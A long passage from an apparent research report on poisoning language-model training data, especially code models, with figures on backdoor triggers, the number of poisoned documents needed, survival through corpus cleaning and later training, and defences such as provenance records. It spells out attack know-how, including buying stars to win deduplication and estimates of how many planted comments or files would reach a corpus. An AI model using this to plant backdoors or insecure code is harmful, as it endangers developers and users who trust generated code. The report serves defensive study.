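In some poisoning experiments, researchers mix the bad samples into a large corpus, as an outsider on GitHub would have to do. In others, they fine-tune a finished model on the poisoned data, which requires control of the model and tends to produce larger measured effects.

### Insecure suggestions in code completion

In the experiments behind the ECB example, Schuster and colleagues poisoned two small code-completion models. One used GPT-2, a language model with a little over 100 million parameters. The other followed the design of Pythia, a completion system built into Microsoft's Visual Studio editor. Both were trained on Python code from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. At the point in one test program where the programmer chooses an encryption mode, the clean GPT-2 model gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8%.

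The researchers then made poisoned files by inserting insecure choices into copies of real code. Most attacks used between 800 and 2,400 files, not all of which contained the insecure setting. After training on these files, the GPT-2 model gave ECB a probability that rounded to 100.0%. In a larger test, the researchers inserted encryption choices into 1,500 other files. The attack raised the share of cases in which ECB was the model's top suggestion from 0% to 100%.

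A narrower version of the attack targeted a single project, where ECB became the top suggestion in 73% of cases, and it almost never did so elsewhere. The training files included correct examples as well as bad ones, so the model learned to associate ECB with the chosen project and safer modes with everything else. In two case studies, the model's confidence in ECB outside the target project fell from about 5% to below 1%, although this comparison is based on only four files. The poisoned model could therefore have scored as safer than the clean one in a security test on ordinary code.

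The targeted attacks in the case studies hardly changed the GPT-2 model's general accuracy. The correct completion was among its top five suggestions 92.6% of the time before the attacks and over 91% of the time afterward.

All these percentages come from fine-tuning the model directly on the bad files, which NIST would class as model poisoning. Schuster and colleagues also added bad files to the training corpus and report that this taught the models to make insecure suggestions as well. For the targeted attack on GPT-2, they used 6,000 files in the corpus, compared with at most 2,400 for direct fine-tuning, which suggests that the model learned less from each file when it was mixed with ordinary code. The study established that poisoned code could produce a plausible, narrow fault. Its corpus was tiny by current standards, so it gave little idea of how many files a modern model would need.

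### Samples that pass code scanners

Two later attacks tested whether corpus builders could remove such files with a static analyser, a program that looks for known weaknesses in code without running it. TrojanPuzzle, from researchers at Microsoft and the universities of California and Virginia, appeared in January 2023. The Russian news site CNews reported in *ИИ для ленивых программистов научился подсовывать им трояны и вирусы* (2023) that the researchers used 5.88 gigabytes of Python from 18,000 repositories and planted three kinds of weakness, including cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers. They planned to judge the result from 400 of the model's suggestions.

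CNews reports 160 poisoned files for every 80,000 lines of code. At 40 characters a line, that would be almost 300,000 poisoned files in a dataset of this size. The correct unit is presumably files rather than lines, which makes the poisoning rate 0.2%.

CodeBreaker followed in 2024. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an extension of TrojanPuzzle that used more advanced language models and got past static analysis tools. The paper also reports that TrojanPuzzle led models to make insecure suggestions. Scanners are still useful, since most insecure code on GitHub and Stack Overflow comes from people who aren't trying to hide anything, but a clean scan is weaker evidence that a file is safe when someone has planted it.

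### Poison with Style

Tran and colleagues ran their own experiments on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (32 billion parameters). They trained it to write vulnerable code only when the programmer's existing code followed a particular formatting style. Formatting, such as spacing and line breaks, normally doesn't change what a program does. Many teams apply one style automatically, so the trigger can appear in a prompt that the attacker can't access.

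They made a separate poisoned model for each of five kinds of weakness. For improper input validation, where a program uses outside data without checking it properly, the poisoned dataset had 19,846 samples, about half of them bad. To test the models, they removed a function from real Python scripts, asked the model to write it, and checked the completed script with CodeQL, a code analyser. The table shows how often CodeQL found the planted weakness. The last column covers 1,000 randomly chosen scripts, and the others cover scripts related to the weakness, such as ones that query a database.

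| Weakness | Poisoned model, with trigger | Poisoned model, without trigger | Original model, with trigger | Poisoned model, random scripts with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 29.8% |
| Command injection (running an attacker's system commands) | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 30.8% |
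| Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection (running an attacker's database commands) | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% |

Random scripts gave lower figures, probably because many of them have no natural place for the weakness. The attack on database code mostly failed, which Tran and colleagues attribute to the original model's careful safety training. CodeQL also labeled the training samples, so the percentages show how well the model learned to write code that CodeQL flags, and some of that code may not be exploitable.

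As in the ECB experiments, a poisoned model could look safer than the original when the trigger was absent. On a set of computer-generated test scripts without the trigger, the original model wrote path-traversal weaknesses 29.3% of the time and the poisoned one 12.8%. There was a smaller drop for cross-site scripting, but none for the other three types of weakness.

The attack reduced the models' general ability somewhat. The original solved 85.4% of the HumanEval programming problems, and the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. The abstract gives the loss for input validation as less than 5%, but the paper's results show a fall of 5.4 percentage points on HumanEval and 6.9 on MBPP, another set of programming problems. Someone who compared the poisoned model with the original would see that it had become worse but would not be able to tell what had caused the decline.

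In this scenario, the attacker publishes the finished model on a site such as Hugging Face and waits for programmers to download it. The attacker plants nothing on GitHub, and some of the results suggest that an attack through GitHub would be considerably harder. Tran and colleagues first trained on a mixture of the poisoned dataset and over 100,000 ordinary samples. The resulting model behaved much like the original, although poisoned samples would have made up about 8% of the mixture if the trial used the full datasets. When they trained on the poisoned dataset alone, the model wrote code with the input-validation weakness on 87.7% of triggered prompts, but an outsider who plants files on GitHub cannot make a developer train on those files separately.

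Tran and colleagues also found that existing vulnerable code from open-source projects made poor training material for the attack, because its quality was low and its functions varied too much. This suggests that even thousands of ordinary insecure files in a corpus are unlikely to create a precise backdoor by accident, though they can still teach a model to write insecure code.

### The 250-document experiments

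None of these code studies set out to measure how the amount of poison needed changes as models grow. To measure this, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. They used four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and trained each on the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for a total of eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus, and they ran each setup three times to allow for chance (8 × 3 × 3 = 72).

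The planted behaviour was simple. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then by random tokens, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

perplexity = exp(L / T),

where L is the same quantity that pretraining pushes down. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text that follows no pattern has a very high perplexity.

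The researchers gave the models 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the output. A rise of 50 means noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The backdoor took hold at about the same point in training regardless of model size, most consistently in the runs with 500 documents.

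Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler attack than making a model produce gibberish. They took a model with 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family (unrelated to the completion system of that name), resumed its training from the halfway point, and trained it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on, and a lower rate only meant that it took longer to reach that number.

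The model usually ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester would be unlikely to set off the backdoor with one. Its scores on standard reading and reasoning tests stayed within about one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's.

The number of poisoned samples mattered most, but their distribution across batches also had an effect. A batch is a group of examples that the training program processes together, and the model adjusts its weights after each one. When many poisoned samples fell into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because the model has to learn it over several successive adjustments. In a real corpus, a few hundred planted files would normally be spread thinly across batches, so this effect gives the builder little protection.

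Fine-tuning produced the same pattern with fewer samples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included the trigger. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the attack success rate:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples. For a success rate of 80%, this gives about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundred times as much data therefore adds only about four samples to what the attacker needs. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their results too.

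In a similar test, they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 samples, and the size of the dataset again had little effect. But the number needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. Raising the service's learning rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number from 90 to 20. So 250 samples is not a universal threshold, even for simple behaviours.

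### Why a fixed percentage does not fit

Before these experiments, researchers usually described pretraining attacks by their poisoning rate. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) had shown that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data could plant several kinds of backdoor. But Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so both the number and the percentage of poisoned samples were the same for every model. The experiment therefore couldn't show which of the two mattered.

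Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage by training larger models on more data. Their 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the percentage were decisive, the largest model would have needed almost 22 times as many documents, about 5,400, but the same 250 were enough.

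This doesn't prove that the necessary number is exactly constant. At every size, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, so the minimum lies somewhere in between. It could have grown by as much as 2.5 times while the corpus grew by 22 times. Suppose that the minimum rises as a power b of the corpus size. Then b can be at most

ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.3.

At that rate of growth, a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, 42 times the size of the largest in the experiment, would need at most about 760 poisoned documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% would imply six and a half million. The lower figure extrapolates well beyond the corpus sizes that Souly and colleagues tested, but even a large error would leave the two figures far apart.

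A more serious limitation is that the behaviours tested, gibberish and German, are easy to recognise and a model can produce them without understanding a program. Inserting a security flaw that fits the surrounding code is harder. Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted documents could make a model write vulnerable code after full pretraining, and their models were all much smaller than today's leading systems. Their paper leaves open whether complicated behaviours need more samples. The code experiments don't settle this either, because the researchers chose the amounts, 800 files or 9,900 samples, and did not search for the minimum.

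### Whether later training removes the behaviour

After a model has learned from a poisoned file, its developer keeps training it, first on more clean text and then in fine-tuning. If this later training removes most backdoors, the number of poisoned files needed to plant them matters less.

In the German experiment, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate fell slowly from near 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had distributed the poisoned samples, but they tested only three arrangements and found no clear rule. When they fine-tuned Llama on poisoned examples and then on about 100,000 clean ones, the attack success rate fell to almost zero.

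They also simulated safety training by giving the poisoned models German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. For the Pythia model, up to 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. These results are encouraging, but the training directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what was planted can't target it this way, and has to rely on the ordinary fine-tuning data happening to oppose it.

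Other studies disagree about whether planted behavior survives later training. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors producing gibberish survived, while those that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. In the comment-section study by Graf and colleagues, planted preferences faded after instruction tuning. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, however, used fine-tuning rather than a poisoned pretraining corpus to give models backdoors, including one that made them write vulnerable code. These backdoors persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models.

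The attack in *Poison with Style* was also durable. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned seven-billion-parameter model on 8,000 secure scripts. The share of triggered prompts that produced faulty input validation went from 97.6% to 97.8%, while the share that produced SQL injection vulnerabilities fell from 72.4% to 60.2%. Adding instructions to write secure code made almost no difference to the larger model.

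This may be partly because training changes the weights most where the model's predictions are wrong. Without the trigger, the poisoned code model already wrote mostly secure input validation, so training on more secure examples had little to correct. Training has much more to correct when a model normally answers German questions in German and every answer in the training data is in English. The amount of poison may matter too, since GPT-3.5-turbo was trained on 90 or 180 poisoned samples and the code model on thousands. Nobody in these studies varied one factor while holding the other constant, so the explanation is a guess.

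### General damage depends on the rate

The absolute number is the better measure for a backdoor, but the poisoning rate still matters for overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that were identical except that one had corrupted text in its corpus. They then compared the perplexity of each pair on clean text. If ε is the poisoning rate, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

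Δ(ε) ≈ C × ε^a,

where C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, because a few hundred documents would have had too small an effect to measure.

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as a corpus becomes cleaner. In a simple model of training, it should be exactly 2. A small amount of poison moves the weights away from their best values by a distance proportional to the poisoning rate ε. The error curve near those values is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, so the extra error grows with the square of the distance. Halving the poisoning rate would then cut the damage to a quarter.

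The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, and changed with the size of the model and during training. Their explanation concerns rare, extreme examples. A learner that ignores such examples misses useful information, while one that pays attention to them gives poisoned data more influence. In a simplified model that they could solve exactly, the best compromise gives an exponent of either

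q / (q + 2) or 2 − 2/q,

depending on whether the amount of data is limited or ample compared with the number of things to learn. The quantity q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they become more extreme. If q is 4, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5. A hundredfold reduction in the poisoning rate would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 22 with limited data and 1,000 with ample data.

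The solvable model is a form of linear regression, far simpler than a language model, and Halder and colleagues offer its connection with real training as a hypothesis. The broader contrast between poisoning's effect on perplexity and its ability to plant a backdoor is better supported. When 0.00016% of the training text is poisoned, even the smaller exponent gives an increase in perplexity of about 0.014% if C is 1. A developer would never notice that increase, yet the same share of poisoned text was enough to plant a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model.

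### When the model can run commands

An insecure suggestion does nothing until a programmer accepts it, and a colleague may still catch it in review, but a coding agent can act on its own output. *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. If an agent has access to a company's files and passwords, the damage could occur before anyone has looked at the code.

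Other Microsoft researchers demonstrated such a backdoor the same month without planting text. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes their technique, Lazarus, which requires access to the stored weights and changes fewer than ten rarely used neurons, small computing units inside the model. The agent works normally until the trigger appears, then runs the attacker's command with whatever permissions it already has. Souly and colleagues leave backdoors that make agents take harmful actions to future research, so their figure of 250 documents is not an estimate for this kind of attack.

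ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam, who considers the concern about sleeper agents valid but says the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He is right that a laboratory demonstration doesn't show how likely an attack is. The possible harm still gives companies a reason to limit what an agent can do, however its model became faulty. Microsoft recommends running generated code in isolation, restricting the agent's network access and permissions, and requiring a person to approve commands with serious consequences.

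### Evidence from deployed models

In all of these experiments, researchers did the poisoning, under conditions they controlled. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show that a backdoor would survive realistic training after pretraining. When Carlini and colleagues examined web-scale datasets in 2023, they knew of no real case of poisoning. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, though Lazarus involves edited weights rather than text planted on public sites.

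A lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence against poisoning because poisoned models are hard to recognise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such models behave normally under almost all conditions. A preference for insecure code would be easier to observe, but it could also have come from thousands of innocent Stack Overflow answers.

Attackers might also decide against poisoning a model because they would have to wait months to learn whether their planted files had worked, whereas FakeGit's operators could steal passwords as soon as someone ran their program. An attacker who wants to reach many programmers through one widely used model might accept the delay. Investigators would have to reproduce the fault and trace it to particular planted files to confirm such an attack, and for a closed model they would need the developer's help.

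## Estimating how much planted text would survive cleaning

Suppose an outsider publishes 250 repositories on GitHub, each with one file that encrypts data in ECB mode. A file can affect a model only if a corpus builder collects it and it survives every stage of cleaning. How many of the 250 reach the training data depends largely on filters that builders designed for other purposes, such as avoiding legal trouble or raising a model's test scores.

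### What BigCode removed from The Stack v2

The Stack v2 is a good example of ordinary cleaning because BigCode published most of the figures for it. According to a reply on Hugging Face, the project took the latest version of each repository, removed near-duplicates and then applied most of its other filters. The figures below come from the dataset's description page, BigCode's *the-stack-v2*, and from Lozhkov and colleagues.

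| Stage | What it removes | Reported effect | A planted ECB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Binary, empty and unreadable files, and files over 10 MB | 3.28 billion different files (67.5 TB) remain | Stays |
| Licence | Copyleft and commercial code | No amount given | Stays if its licence is permissive or missing |
| Near-deduplication | All but one of each group of similar files | 67.5 TB falls to 32.1 TB | Goes if BigCode keeps a similar file instead |
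| Format filters and cuts to some languages | Generated code, data files, surplus Java and JavaScript | In 32 common languages, 784 million files fall to 528 million | Usually stays |
| Malware scan | Files that match known malware | 59,442 of 654 million files go (0.009%) | Stays |
| Removal requests | Code whose owners object | 22,066 files go | Stays |

The format filters drop files with more than 100,000 lines, very long lines or few letters, and files with a note near the top saying a program generated them. A short encryption tool has none of these features. Volunteers also reviewed about 1,000 file types and excluded 130, but they judged the types rather than individual files.

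A file's chance of surviving cleaning depends heavily on its language. About 99% of the deduplicated Python files reached the largest StarCoder2 training set, compared with 40% of the Java files and 6% of the HTML files. Java lost so many files mainly because BigCode cut its data from 480 to 200 gigabytes to keep it from outweighing other languages. That cut would incidentally have removed many planted Java files.

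The malware scan is the only stage that looks for malicious files. It compares each file with signatures of known malware, so it wouldn't flag a file just for using ECB. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that a scan of the first version of The Stack marked 654 files as unsafe, and warns that undetected malicious code may remain.

BigCode cleaned Wikipedia and Stack Overflow less than it cleaned the code. It neither deduplicated them nor scanned them for malware. It dropped Stack Overflow questions with fewer than three answers. It also dropped questions whose answers seemed to be about something else, because the data dump had paired some questions with the wrong answers. An answer that used ECB, posted to a popular encryption question, would have passed both checks.

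BigCode filtered pull requests much more heavily. It started with about 300 million and kept 3.3 million, or 1.1%, with a limit of about 100 from any very active repository. If an outsider had persuaded a project to accept a bad change, the pull request discussion would probably still have been left out, although the changed file could have entered the corpus with the rest of the project's code.

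### Which copy deduplication keeps

*The Stack* (2022) justifies near-deduplication by its effect on benchmark results. To decide whether two files are near-duplicates, BigCode's software compares the sets of five-word runs in them, A and B, using the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The similarity of two files is the number of five-word runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two files together. The software estimates this similarity and groups files that score 0.7 or more. Suppose someone copies a 200-word encryption file and changes CBC to ECB in one place. Each version has 196 runs, five of which contain the changed word. The files therefore share 191 of 201 different runs, a similarity of 0.95, and only one of them stays in the corpus.

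Lozhkov and colleagues kept the copy from the repository with more stars and forks, and used the date of the latest commit to break ties. This rule will normally discard a poisoned copy of a popular project and keep the original. But stars are cheap to buy, so for a little-known project the rule could keep the poisoned copy instead.

Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (2026), the newest version of the dataset, still ranks copies by stars first. It started with more than 110 terabytes from 224 million repositories. Its training edition has 15.9 terabytes but includes at least one file from 173 million (77%) of those repositories. The crawler collected forks only if they had five or more stars. Hugging Face describes no malware scan for this version and warns that the dataset may contain malicious code.

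Deduplication can also raise the poisoning rate. If an attacker's 250 files all differ from one another and from everything else in the corpus, they all survive while the rest shrinks from 67.5 to 32.1 terabytes, so the poisoning rate more than doubles. This matters little for a backdoor, because the number of poisoned files hasn't changed.

### Faulty code in a reproduced pipeline

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on deliberately bad code. They collected 1,003 code samples from Poison Fountain, the activists' service that supplies faulty text to crawlers, and ran them through a reproduction of StarCoder2's pipeline. Three researchers read 164 of the samples and found faults in 66.5% of them, mostly broken logic or misuse of real functions.

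The pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of a comparison set of 2,000 ordinary GitHub files. Of the surviving samples that the researchers had read, 65.2% were faulty, almost the same proportion as before cleaning. The filters checked the form of the code, and nearly all of it had valid syntax.

These percentages cover only part of the process. Zhang and colleagues assumed that someone had already put the code in public repositories, and their pipeline had no licence check or malware scan. They also processed a few thousand files rather than billions, so deduplication presumably had far fewer copies to find. BigCode found that about 40% of permissively licensed files were exact or near-duplicates, which suggests that well under 95% of ordinary files would survive deduplication in a full corpus. Poison Fountain generates new code for each request, so deduplication would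 remove a smaller share of its samples.

Survival of the service's prose varied much more across three web-text pipelines: C4's kept 50.8%, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. Most of the losses came from a rule that most words in a document must contain a letter, which technical writing full of symbols and numbers tends to break. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3% of a set of real technical documentation. The filter is discarding material that a code model needs, and a builder could mistake the low survival of poisoned text for good security.

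### HalfLife: following a comment into a corpus

The study by Graf and colleagues is more complete because it begins before the text is on a page. They call their method HalfLife and apply it to comments that an outsider leaves on other people's websites. Its main formula multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable).

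The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the chance that the crawler and the text-extraction software keep a comment, given that the page accepts comments. Without these conditions, the formula would be misleading, because pages that accept comments may differ from other pages in ways that affect the filters.

For the first term, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 edition of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of those pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on live sites. The extraction software used for Dolma 3 kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

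The last term covers three sets of filters. Rules about length, repetition and web addresses passed 28.8% of the pages. Language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Together that makes 5.5%, and deduplication of whole pages removed nothing further. The overall inclusion probability is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Pages with their original comments passed the last stage slightly more often, at 7.2%. The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a short comment survives probably depends mostly on the rest of the page. This would also explain why survival did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise the comments.

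One real case offers a small check on this kind of multiplication. Zhang and colleagues knew of 36 pages from Nepenthes, the endless maze for crawlers, in two editions of Common Crawl that feed FineWeb. Their reproduced filters kept 3.0% of such pages, so about one of the 36 should have survived. They searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those editions and found one. One page is too few to confirm the rate, but it shows that such material can reach a published training corpus.

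Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison assumes an attacker who tries every page in Common Crawl, and it sets a share of pages before cleaning against a share of documents after it. If pages with comments survived cleaning as often as other pages do, that attacker would reach about 2.4% of the cleaned documents (3.4% × 71.9%). Comment sections therefore expose far more documents to poisoning than Wikipedia does, but neither percentage measures how many of them a realistic attacker could poison.

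Advertisements turned out not to be a workable way to plant text, even though anyone can pay to place one on thousands of sites. The researchers examined over a million advertising slots in saved pages and found no text advertisements. 92.9% of the slots held only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. The researchers then opened 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the code. Most slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame that text extraction can't read. The little text they found in the page itself came from Google's automatic suggestions or stray program code. The second term of the formula is therefore practically zero, however many advertisements an attacker buys.

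### Rewriting by a language model

Some model developers have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase planted text that had already passed the quality filters. Random characters after a trigger survived in only 1.2% of documents. When a trigger was attached to a harmful answer, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents and the answer in 70.0%. Claims that one product is better than another survived in 65.3%.

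Rewriting would have removed nearly all of the gibberish that the 250-document experiments relied on. It would do much less against a fluent paragraph that recommends ECB, since a good paraphrase would keep the recommendation. The test covered only prose, so it doesn't show whether a planted weakness would survive a model's rewrite of code.

### What the planted comments did to models

To find out whether such comments affect models trained on them, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3. They added short texts that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They then tested each model on pairs of statements that were identical except that the companies' names were swapped, and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the statement favouring the company the added texts had promoted.

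At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model preferred the favoured name 71.5% of the time, up 19 points from 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean examples, the rise was only 2.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 20 test statements for each pair of names. The smallest model kept more of the effect, with a rise of 18.6 points before tuning and 7.4 after it.

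The results before tuning also support the view that the amount of poison matters more than the rate, because similar amounts had similar effects even though one rate was ten times the other. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the smallest model therefore trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference rose by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the largest model trained on 520,000, and its preference rose by 11.2 points.

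These experiments all concern opinions about companies. Instruction tuning might also remove a model's learned preference for one library, but the experiments don't show whether it would weaken a habit of writing insecure code.

### A worked estimate

Suppose an outsider tries to leave a comment on 100,000 pages chosen at random from Common Crawl. By the HalfLife figures, about 3,400 of the pages would accept comments, text extraction would keep about 2,440 of those comments, and about 134 would survive the Dolma 3 filters.

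If each comment survived cleaning independently of the others, the actual number would usually fall within about 25 of that estimate. In practice, a single new rule in the extraction software could remove every comment from one publishing system, so the comments are not independent and the auditor should allow for a much wider range.

The next table changes one stage at a time. The last column shows how many random pages the outsider would have to try for 250 comments to remain in the corpus.

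| Change | Inclusion probability | Expected from 100,000 pages | Pages needed for 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 134 | 186,000 |
| The outsider can use only comment forms that need no account | 0.030% | 30 | 820,000 |
| The builder strips out comments but misses one in ten | 0.013% | 13 | 1.9 million |
| A language model rewrites the text, and the comment states a preference | 0.088% | 88 | 285,000 |
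| A language model rewrites the text, and the comment contains gibberish | 0.0016% | 1.6 | 15 million |

The second row uses a separate count by Graf and colleagues, who found that 23% of pages with comment sections had forms that didn't require an account. The third row's one in ten is an assumption. If it holds, stripping out comments could be among the most effective changes, and the builder can do it without help from any website.

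The first term should be left out if the estimate counts only posted comments, because an outsider can see which pages have a comment section and skip the 96.6% that don't. The inclusion probability is then 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so 250 surviving comments would take about 6,300 posted ones. The auditor should state whether an "attempt" means a page visited or a comment posted, since the choice changes the answer thirtyfold.

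The estimate also doesn't account for moderation. Graf and colleagues did not measure how many comments spam filters and site owners would delete before the crawler arrived, or how often Common Crawl would return to a page. If only one comment in ten survived until the crawl, the outsider would need to post 63,000 comments.

Comments are much shorter than the documents in the backdoor experiments, so 250 comments would be a far smaller dose than 250 documents. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. The smallest dose given to the largest HalfLife model, 520,000 tokens, would be roughly 10,000 comments. Placing that many would take about 7.7 million random pages, or about 260,000 posted comments even without moderation. By this measure, changing a model's preferences through comment sections is much harder than the figure of 250 suggests.

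### Why the Wikipedia figure isn't comparable

The 2022 estimate for Wikipedia was 6.5%, about 50 times the 0.13% for comments. The two numbers rest on different assumptions.

| Assumption | Comments, 0.13% | Wikipedia, 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider attempts | A comment on any crawled page, even one with no comment section | An edit to an article |
| Timing | The comment is on the page when the crawler arrives | The outsider makes the edit shortly before the snapshot |
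| Removal by people | Ignored | Includes reverts, but not bans or limits on editing speed |
| Where the count ends | After the corpus filters | At the snapshot, before any cleaning |
| Evidence | Simulated comments on pages from December 2025 | Edits from 2021 and 2022, under the old snapshot system |

Most of the gap comes from the first row. Once the outsider has found a page that takes comments, the probability is 4%, fairly close to 6.5%. Accounting for the corpus filters might not lower the Wikipedia estimate much, at least for StarCoder2, because BigCode did little cleaning of its own on the Wikipedia text.

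### The missing figures for GitHub and Stack Overflow

For GitHub, the first term is close to 1, because anyone with an account can publish a repository. Zhang and colleagues give a figure for the format filters. None of these studies measures how likely a planted repository is to stay online until a crawler or archive copies it, to pass the licence check, or to survive deduplication against a full corpus. If planted files were certain to get through all three steps, 267 different files would be enough to leave 250 after the format filters. If the combined probability were one in ten, the outsider would need about 2,700 files.

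Even less data is available for Stack Overflow. The missing figures include the chances that an insecure answer stays up until the next data release, that its question has enough answers, and that the answer passes BigCode's check for mismatched answers. The low deletion rate suggests that ordinary answers are likely to stay up until the next release, but planted ones might attract more attention, especially if one account posted hundreds of them.

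A corpus builder can estimate some of these probabilities without planting anything. For GitHub, they could draw 1,000 repositories at random from GH Archive's records for the months before the crawl and count how many have files in the finished corpus. Repeating the count after each stage would show where the losses occur. This sample is large enough to estimate the overall share to within about three percentage points, but too small for rare events. Even if none of the 1,000 appeared, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, more than twice the HalfLife estimate for comments.

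## Screening the data, testing the model and tracing a fault

Ordinary cleaning keeps most well-formed code, good or bad, so a corpus builder who wants to exclude planted files needs extra steps. Keeping records and limiting how much any one account supplies takes little effort and makes an attack harder. Software that tries to detect poison directly has worked much less well. Some planted files will probably get through, so the builder also has to test the finished model and be ready to respond when a user reports a bad suggestion.

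### Recording where each file came from

Most of the later steps depend on provenance, the record of where an item came from, who published it and when the builder collected it. The record should identify the exact revision, using the commit identifier on GitHub, the revision number on Wikipedia, and the post number and last edit date on Stack Overflow. A checksum of the text as it entered the corpus is also useful, because cleaning can change a file. At 300 bytes an item, records for the 528 million files that passed BigCode's format filters would take about 160 gigabytes, which is small compared with terabytes of code.

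The builder should also record which duplicates each surviving file replaced. If deduplication kept one copy out of forty and that copy turns out to be poisoned, some of the other thirty-nine may contain the same poison, and one of them could enter the next edition of the corpus.

None of this shows that a file is safe, since someone may have hijacked the account or faked the author's name. The record is useful once something else raises suspicion. If GitHub suspends an account, for example, a builder with good records can find every file from it within minutes. With only the text, the builder would have to search the whole corpus for those files.

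### Waiting before using new code

A hold-back period for Wikipedia lets a builder apply later reverts. GitHub has no equivalent, so a builder who waits relies on GitHub to delete malicious repositories or on maintainers to fix weaknesses. The builder could collect code in January, revisit every repository in April, drop those that have disappeared and take the corrected version of any file with a security fix.

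With a project's full history, the builder doesn't have to wait. They can check that the repository still exists and take its newest revision that is at least 90 days old. Authors can set the dates on their own commits, so the date when an archive first recorded the revision is safer to use.

The drawback of a 90-day wait is that the model learns about new libraries three months late. The wait helps mostly against malware and spam, and does little about ordinary insecure code, which went almost three years on average without a warning in the cases that Jallow and colleagues traced.

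### Limiting what one account can contribute

Schuster and colleagues considered whether a builder could spot their attack by its size. They planted at least 800 files, with about 180,000 lines of code. In a single repository, this would have looked unusual, because only 1.5% of the repositories in their corpus had more files or bigger ones. But dropping every repository with more than 180,000 lines would have removed about 42% of the code.

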